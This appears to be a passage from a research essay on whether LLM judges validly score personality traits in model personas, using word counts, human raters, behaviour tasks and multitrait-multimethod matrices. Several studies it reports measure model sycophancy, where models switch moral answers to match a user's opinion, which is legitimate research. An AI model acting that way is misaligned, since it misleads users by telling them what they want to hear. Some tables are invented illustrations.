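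Exaggeration is another likely cause. The prompt required every update to "reflect the person's character", whereas people post about plenty of things that don't. In one example, which the researchers chose for its extreme predictor score, Flan-PaLM played a disagreeable persona and wrote "I hate people" over and over. Such examples aren't typical, and the model is old, but they show that a predictor trained on people can give a caricature an extreme score, just as a language model judge can.

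The predictor learned from people's posts, so its success is evidence against a private code that only language models share. A researcher would have to look at the level of the scores as well as the correlation to tell whether a persona expresses a trait faithfully or exaggerates it. If a predictor correlates at 0.38 with people's questionnaires, people one standard deviation above average on the questionnaire will score about 0.38 standard deviations above average on their posts. If a persona written to match such a person scored 1.5, it would display the trait about four times as strongly as those people usually do.

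### When a model's style moves the score

A personality predictor trained on people's writing relies on differences in wording reflecting differences between writers. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity in the Age of Large Language Models*, tested what happens when a language model edits the text. They had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro rewrite 2,348 essays by students with self-reported Big Five scores, using neutral instructions such as "Rephrase the following text". The essays' meaning stayed much the same, and the students' personalities were unchanged.

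The researchers trained classifiers on the original essays to tell high from low levels of each trait. On the rewritten essays, the classifiers' average F1 score fell from 0.66 to 0.60, where guessing would give 0.51. Rewriting also systematically made the writers look less extraverted (effect size d = 0.52), more agreeable (d = 0.27) and more open (d = 0.21).

The 0.52 compares how often predictions flipped in each direction across many runs of the classifiers, so it doesn't mean that the average author's extraversion score fell by half a standard deviation. Some classifiers used word frequencies, some used OpenAI's embeddings, and one, Longformer, is itself a neural language model. Accuracy fell with both word frequencies and embeddings, but the 0.52 appears to combine results from different classifiers, so it doesn't measure how far a pure word count would shift.

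A separate analysis with LIWC and similar dictionaries found that some links between words and traits remained after the texts were rewritten. The correlation between neuroticism and negative-emotion words was 0.19 in the originals and 0.20 after rewriting. The correlation between extraversion and pronouns fell only slightly, from 0.064 to 0.055, but became statistically insignificant, and Sourati and colleagues list it as lost. In *Secret Keepers* (2024), the correlation between openness and the word "I" was −0.13 in the originals and between −0.07 and −0.14 after rewriting, depending on the model and the instruction.

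Newer models also change the words that these methods count. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, had GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku revise 86 student essays about self-driving cars. When asked for a general revision, the models used 40 to 60 percent fewer pronouns and 57 to 90 percent more adjectives. Even when asked to make only minimal edits, they cut pronouns by 31 to 56 percent. When the students revised their own essays, most such changes were under 5 percent. The models also used more positive and more negative words, so scores from a predictor that relies on emotion words could shift in either direction.

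These shifts can also be uneven, with the error depending on both the model and the persona. In *Decoding AI Authorship*, which tested models that are now old, Donald Trump's tweets had a median tone of 20 on LIWC's scale, where higher scores are more cheerful. GPT-4o's imitations scored 76, Claude Sonnet 3.5's scored 34 and Gemini 1.5 Pro's scored 3. Barack Obama's tweets also had a median of 20, but all three models' imitations of him scored 78 or more.

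### What word counts miss

Two of the ten words in "I would love to say that the party was great" are positive, so the sentence scores 20 percent for positive emotion, twice as much as the enthusiastic sentence above. A language model judge would probably notice that the speaker didn't enjoy the party. Words also change meaning with the subject. Schwartz and colleagues cite the warning that "crude" may be negative in a student essay but neutral in a report about crude oil.

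Word-based scores are unstable for short replies. In a 20-word reply, a single word can change a score by 5 percentage points, so researchers have to combine many replies to get a meaningful score. The meta-analysis by Koutsoumpis and colleagues found that correlations with personality were mostly stronger in longer texts.

Open-vocabulary weights avoid some of the assumptions built into fixed categories, but they can still encode the same stereotypes. If people who consider themselves extraverted write "party" more often, the predictor will give the word a high weight, and a persona that keeps mentioning parties will score highly with both the predictor and the judge.

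A researcher could reduce this problem by dividing the predictor's words into two groups: those that appear in definitions of the trait, along with their close synonyms, and the rest. If a persona raises the score only through the first group, it is probably reproducing the textbook description of the trait. If it also changes less obvious words as the trait does in people, the display is more lifelike. This still wouldn't show how the target behaves, and a capable model may also have learned how the less obvious words relate to the trait.

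### Reading agreement and disagreement

A word-based score and a judge's score can agree without either measuring the trait. As noted earlier, GPT judges' scores for people's Facebook posts correlated with self-reports at about 0.29, and LIWC's categories together correspond to a correlation of about 0.23. If judges and word counts agreed only because both tracked the self-reported trait, they would correlate with each other at about 0.07 (0.29 × 0.23). A much higher correlation would mean that both were responding to something else in the text, most likely the display. Strong agreement is therefore evidence that the judge has read the display correctly, but little evidence of the tendency behind it.

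Because a model's style shifts the counts, the researcher should compare changes and not raw scores. The comparison should use the same target with and without the persona, on the same tasks and with replies of similar length. The results can then be read as follows:

| Change in judge's score | Change in word-based score | Most likely reading | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Up, about as much as in people with that trait level | The text shows signs that go with the trait in human writing | Test behaviour |
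| Up | Up by far more than in people | The display is exaggerated | Compare with people's texts on the same task |
| Up | None | The judge used context that the count missed, or a convention that only models share | Ask people to read the texts |
| None | Up | Irony, repetition or a change of topic raised the count, or the judge missed the display | Check which words raised the score |

The third row needs the most care because a subtle display of a trait can look the same as a judge's mistake. Word counts are worst at recognising traits that people show through what they do, as in the earlier reply that asked to bring a newcomer to the party. Discarding every text on which the two methods disagree would therefore leave a higher share of stereotyped texts, as the dataset filters described earlier do.

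## Human raters, behaviour and combined study designs

Researchers who check a model judge usually ask people to rate the same text. The value of these ratings as an outside check depends on which texts the raters see and what they already believe about the trait.

### People and judges on the same 200 replies

*PERSONA* (February 2026) presents its human ratings as an answer to circularity. The researchers changed a model's personality through activation steering, using ten descriptions such as "outgoing" and "solitary". For each description, the model answered five questions at four steering strengths, from suppressing the trait to strongly boosting it, for a total of 200 replies. Three human experts and two models, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, then scored every reply from 1 to 5. The experts couldn't see the steering strengths or anyone else's scores.

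Each judge's scores correlated with the experts' average at 0.91 overall, and at 0.87 or more for every description. The average scores were almost identical, at 3.28 for both judges and 3.29 for the experts, so the judges were not too generous or too strict overall.

However, each correlation comes from only 20 replies, so the 95 percent confidence interval around 0.91 runs from about 0.78 to 0.96. The experts also used the judges' rubric, which may explain some of the agreement.

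The four steering strengths also made agreement easier by producing a wide range of replies. In the study's main experiment, the average "outgoing" score rose from 23 out of 100 at the lowest strength to 98 at the highest. But the wide range probably doesn't fully explain the agreement, because "dependable" replies scored almost the same at three of the four strengths and the judges still agreed with the experts at 0.88 and 0.87.

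### How choosing extreme replies raises agreement

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (May 2026) checked its judge, GPT-4.1-mini, on a much easier sample. Two people compared pairs of texts for evil, sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), impoliteness or humour. In every pair, the judge had scored one text below 20 out of 100 and the other above 70. One person agreed with the judge on 109 of 120 pairs and the other on 173 of 190, both 91 percent, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

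People and judges are most likely to disagree about middling texts, and this check left those out. The table shows how much that can matter. In this invented example, a judge's scores correlate with people's at only 0.5 across all texts, and both sets of scores follow a bell curve:

| Texts in the check | Correlation | Pairs on which a person agrees with the judge |
|---|---|---|
| All texts | 0.50 | 67% |
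| Judge's top and bottom quarters | 0.62 | 84% |
| Judge's top and bottom tenths | 0.72 | 92% |

In the last two rows, each pair contains one text from the top and one from the bottom. A fairly mediocre judge could therefore reach about 91 percent agreement. The judge in the persona-vector study may be much better than that, but the check can't show whether it is.

Statisticians call this selection the extreme groups approach. Preacher, Rucker and colleagues (2005), in *Use of the Extreme Groups Approach*, warned that it has drawbacks researchers often overlook. Preacher (2015) explains that it usually inflates correlations, especially those near 0.5, and that researchers shouldn't apply the inflated figures to the whole population. But *How to Enhance the Power to Detect Brain–Behavior Correlations With Limited Resources* points out that a true correlation of zero stays at zero on average,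 so the 91 percent is good evidence that the judge and the two people recognise some of the same signs.

In the persona-vector study, the researchers used a text to find a trait inside the model only if the judge scored it above 50. The human check included no texts scored between 20 and 70, so it did not test the judge near the cut-off, where mistakes would change which texts the study kept. The researchers acknowledge that the judge may have systematic preferences about how a model should express a trait.

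A fairer check includes texts from the whole range of scores. Contreras gave human raters replies from the low, middle and high thirds of the judges' scores. Agreement between people and judges averaged 0.51, but that figure compares models' average scores rather than scores for single replies.

### What raters who share the stereotype can confirm

Agreement between human raters and the judge can't show that a trait score predicts anything, even if the sample they rate is perfectly chosen. In the starting example of the path model, a person who reads the display as accurately as the judge does will agree with the judge at 0.81 (0.9 × 0.9), however weakly the display is linked to behaviour. People also know the stereotype of an extravert, so if a person and the judge both give the party reply a 5, they confirm only that the reply sounds extraverted.

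People's ratings would be more informative if they were based on different material from the judge's. For example, the judge could read a target's chat messages while people watch the same target work with others on a later task. The raters might still apply a stereotype to what they see, but they could not agree with the judge merely by noticing the same phrases.

### Testing whether behaviour follows the persona

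*The Personality Illusion* (September 2025) compared self-reports with behaviour in 12 post-trained models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In a task measuring sycophancy, a model answered a moral dilemma, then received it again with a user's opposing opinion, and the researchers recorded whether it changed its answer. In a card game measuring risk-taking, a model chose how many of 32 cards to turn over after being told that some carried penalties.

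The researchers gave the models an agreeable persona and tested which scores predicted that the persona was in use. An increase of one standard deviation in self-reported agreeableness multiplied the odds that it was in use by about 50 (a coefficient of 3.95), while the same increase in sycophancy multiplied them by only 1.03 (a coefficient of 0.03). A persona with strong self-control likewise changed the models' self-descriptions but had no clear effect on their risk-taking.

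Without these personas, only about 24 percent of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant. Of those, 52 percent were in the direction that research on people would predict, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. For the largest Qwen model, 82 percent of its links were in the predicted direction. All these models are now old, and newer models' self-descriptions may match their behaviour more closely.

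*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (June 2026), by some of the same researchers, tested 11 models on four tasks: the card game, sycophancy, honesty about confidence, and implicit bias. For the first three, the strongest correlations between any Big Five trait and behaviour were only 0.06 to 0.07. Across all four tasks, 3 of 88 combinations of model, task and trait were significant, and only one of those was in the expected direction.

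The researchers got those figures by varying the random seed, the amount of randomness in the model's output and the general system prompt, while keeping the persona constant. If a model's personality hardly varies, its trait scores can't correlate strongly with anything. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether a model told to be extraverted will behave differently from one told to be introverted.

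The study's persona experiment addressed that question more directly, though it used questions about specific intentions instead of the Big Five. Having the models play 30 characters made their answers more consistent between conversations than varying the settings did in 75 percent of model-task combinations. But if a model's answers had failed to predict its behaviour across conversations before, they still failed to when it played the characters.

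### Are the tasks to blame?

Traits predict specific behaviour only weakly in people too. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* puts the usual upper limit of the correlation at about 0.20. An agreeable person may be kind to a friend and still refuse to change a moral judgment. A weak link between a persona's agreeableness and its sycophancy could therefore be realistic.

Suppose agreeableness correlates with sycophancy at 0.20 in people, and the agreeable persona represents someone two standard deviations above average. A human-like effect would then raise sycophancy by roughly 0.4 standard deviations, which would give a coefficient of about 0.4 in the 2025 study. The study's coefficients ranged from −0.05 to 0.32 across its three ways of writing the persona. Most of the evidence suggests a smaller effect than 0.4, but the top of the range isn't far below it. The very large effect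 on self-reports is much harder to call human-like.

More specific questions sometimes predict behaviour better. In the 2026 study, models answered questions about their intentions or attitudes toward the task itself, such as whether they intended to turn over cards carefully. When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, the answers correlated with behaviour at 0.22 for the card game, 0.47 for sycophancy and 0.67 for honesty. However, the questions described a particular policy, such as avoiding losses, and the models tended to adopt it. When the researchers moved the task to a separate conversation, the correlation fell only to 0.53 for honesty, but to −0.07 for sycophancy.

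The behaviour was also unstable. Models' sycophancy in the two conversations correlated at −0.02, compared with 0.98 for implicit bias. The questionnaire came before the task in only one of the conversations, which probably caused some of the instability. Still, if a behaviour depends this much on what came earlier in the conversation, no trait score can predict it well. Researchers should check that a behaviour repeats before they use it to test a judge.

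### The multitrait–multimethod matrix

Campbell and Fiske designed their matrix to separate the effect of a trait from the effect of the method used to measure it. Lancaster University's *Multitrait-multimethod matrix* explains that a researcher measures at least two distinct traits, each by at least two methods. The matrix shows every correlation between the scores, with each score's reliability on the diagonal.

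Suppose a researcher measures extraversion and agreeableness in a large set of personas. A model judge scores both traits from chat messages. A program also counts behaviour in a later game: how often each persona starts a conversation, for extraversion, and how often it gives points to a struggling player, for agreeableness. The invented results, with reliabilities in brackets, are:

| | Judge: extraversion | Judge: agreeableness | Behaviour: extraversion | Behaviour: agreeableness |
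|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: extraversion | (0.90) | | | |
| Judge: agreeableness | 0.68 | (0.90) | | |
| Behaviour: extraversion | 0.20 | 0.05 | (0.70) | |
| Behaviour: agreeableness | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.15 | (0.70) |

The researcher compares three averages:

- Same trait, different methods: 0.20
- Different traits, same method: 0.415, the average of 0.68 and 0.15
- Different traits, different methods: 0.05

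The last figure is a baseline, because those scores share neither a trait nor a method. Sharing a method adds 0.365 to the correlation (0.415 − 0.05), more than the 0.15 added by sharing a trait (0.20 − 0.05). This is mainly because of the judge, whose extraversion scores correlate much more strongly with its own agreeableness scores (0.68) than with extraverted behaviour (0.20).

Perhaps the judge gives high scores on both traits to any cheerful, friendly text. The number of conversations a persona starts and the number of points it gives away correlate at only 0.15, and the correlation should be higher if the personas really combined the two traits. A researcher who checked only the judge's reliability, which was 0.90, would not have noticed a problem.

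The judge's extraversion score still contains some information specific to extraversion, since it predicts starting conversations better than it predicts giving away points (0.20 against 0.05).

### Using the matrix with language models

A multitrait-multimethod matrix is a stronger test of validity when its methods differ more. Serapio-García and colleagues used two personality questionnaires as their methods, and the same model answered both. By Campbell and Fiske's definitions, agreement between two such similar methods is closer to reliability than to validity. A matrix that compares a model judge with human raters has a similar weakness if both read the same replies.

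Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations*, used more varied methods. They had language models play famous people and characters, and anonymous users whose personas each came from a single chatbot conversation. Each persona filled in a questionnaire on six narrow traits, such as assertiveness, and wrote open answers that a model judge scored. The personas also chose from listed actions in 30 situations. Each action had a score fixed in advance, so this part needed no judge.

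Self-descriptions correlated with the chosen actions at 0.69 to 0.80 across the three datasets, and with the judged answers at 0.59 to 0.71. These are far higher than the correlations for the card game or sycophancy. One likely reason is that the researchers wrote the situations to test the same six traits as the questionnaire. Choosing an action from a list is also still a statement about what the persona would do rather than actual behaviour.

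Zhang and colleagues then used Campbell and Fiske's criteria to test whether scores for the same trait agreed across methods more than scores for different traits did. Same-trait scores agreed more in 68, 75 and 63 percent of the tests on the three datasets. A general habit of giving high or low answers wouldn't produce this pattern, so the personas' traits were at least partly distinct. But Zhang and colleagues say they can't separate what is specific to the persona from the model's own style, because one model produced all the answers for each persona. A model with a detailed stereotype of each trait might also pass these tests.

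### Method variance in machine-scored interviews

A study of job interviews shows that the matrix can change what a good agreement figure means. In *Automating Personality-Based Employment Interviews*, Sylvara, Wang and colleagues had a chatbot interview 130 American students and 88 working adults. The interviewees described how they had behaved in situations chosen to reveal each Big Five trait. Three people, Llama 3.1 and a program trained on the human scores scored the answers. The interviewees also filled in a questionnaire.

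Llama's scores agreed well with the human raters' scores for the same trait, at 0.68 for students and 0.73 for workers. But Llama and the raters read the same answers and used the same scoring guide. The matrix, which covered all four methods, gave a less encouraging result:

| | Students | Workers |
|---|---|---|
| Same trait, different methods | 0.404 | 0.427 |
| Added by sharing a trait | 0.196 | 0.110 |
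| Added by sharing a method | 0.142 | 0.245 |

Sylvara and colleagues conclude that the method had a stronger effect than the trait, and report a single difference of −0.074. Their other figures don't support that number for either group, since subtracting the last row from the one above it gives +0.054 for students and −0.135 for workers. The method therefore had the stronger effect only among workers, though the scores separated the traits poorly in both groups. Because the figures average over all four methods, they don't show how much of this poor separation came from Llama.

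Short answers may have contributed. Interviewees typed an average of 48 words per question, compared with 166 in earlier interviews conducted by people. A rater with so little text may rely on a general impression of the candidate.

The scores had some predictive value despite separating the traits poorly. Llama's agreeableness scores improved predictions of how often people reported helping colleagues and doing other extra work. They explained 4 percent of the variation among students and 8 percent among workers beyond what the questionnaire explained. None of the machine scores improved predictions of job performance. People reported all these outcomes themselves, so the results don't show whether the scores predict observed behaviour.

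### A study that combines the checks

One study could test for favouritism, a shared stereotype and a real link with behaviour at the same time. For extraversion, it might work like this:

- Models: Four model families supply the targets and judges, as in the crossed test described earlier. The judges score agreeableness as well as extraversion, for comparison.
- Personas: Each target plays the same 200 characters. Some are obvious extraverts and introverts, some show the trait subtly, and some have a manner that conflicts with their habits.
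- Human text: Another 200 people answer the same messages at a similar length, and the researchers mix their answers with the models' without labels.
- Human raters: At least five people rate a sample of texts from the whole range of the judges' scores. They don't know who wrote a text, which persona it came from or how the judges scored it, and they don't see the judges' rubric.
- Behaviour: In a separate session, every persona and every person plays a puzzle game with 20 turns. On each turn, they can work alone or start a conversation with another player, and both choices earn the same points. A program counts the conversations.

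The expected link is weak, so a study needs many personas to detect it. Detecting a correlation of 0.20 with 80 percent probability takes about 195 personas. Collecting more replies from each persona makes its score more precise but doesn't increase the number of personas.

The target keeps its persona prompt during the game, because without it the game would test the default assistant. Nothing in the game requires the target to be sociable. The researchers should first check that a player has a similar number of conversations each time they play, and that this number correlates with extraversion in people.

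The texts also have to give the judge a fair chance. Some messages should ask how the persona spent a free weekend, so that the answers contain evidence about choices as well as tone. The most informative cases are those where the two conflict. In this invented example, a judge could follow either one:

| Persona | Conversations started | Score from a judge that follows tone | Score from a judge that follows choices |
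|---|---|---|---|
| Gushes about people and sees friends every evening | 14 | 5 | 5 |
| Writes plainly and sees friends every evening | 14 | 3 | 4 |
| Gushes about people and spends every free evening alone | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Writes plainly and spends every free evening alone | 4 | 2 | 1 |

Circularity would be the best explanation if three results occurred together. First, judges from all four families would give the gushing loner a higher extraversion score than the plain-spoken friend. Second, the judges' scores for the models' texts would recover the obvious personas but fail to predict conversations. Third, their scores for the human texts would predict conversations, which would show that the game works and that the judges can recognise extraversion in people. If the blind raters made the same mistake as the judges, that would suggest that people share the stereotype, but it would not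 make the scores valid.

The opposite result would be strong evidence against circularity. The judges would score the plain-spoken friend above the gushing loner on extraversion. Their extraversion scores would predict conversations about as well for models as for people, and better than their agreeableness scores would. The extraversion scores should also predict conversations among personas assigned the same level of extraversion. If they don't, the judges add nothing to the researchers' own labels.

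Favouritism would appear as the family effect described earlier, and the blind raters would agree with the judges from other families. This could happen with or without a shared stereotype.

The result might also differ between kinds of persona. If the scores predicted behaviour for obvious personas but not for subtle or conflicting ones, researchers could use the judge to confirm a strong, consistent persona. They couldn't rely on it to predict whether a target that merely sounds outgoing will seek company when it has a choice.
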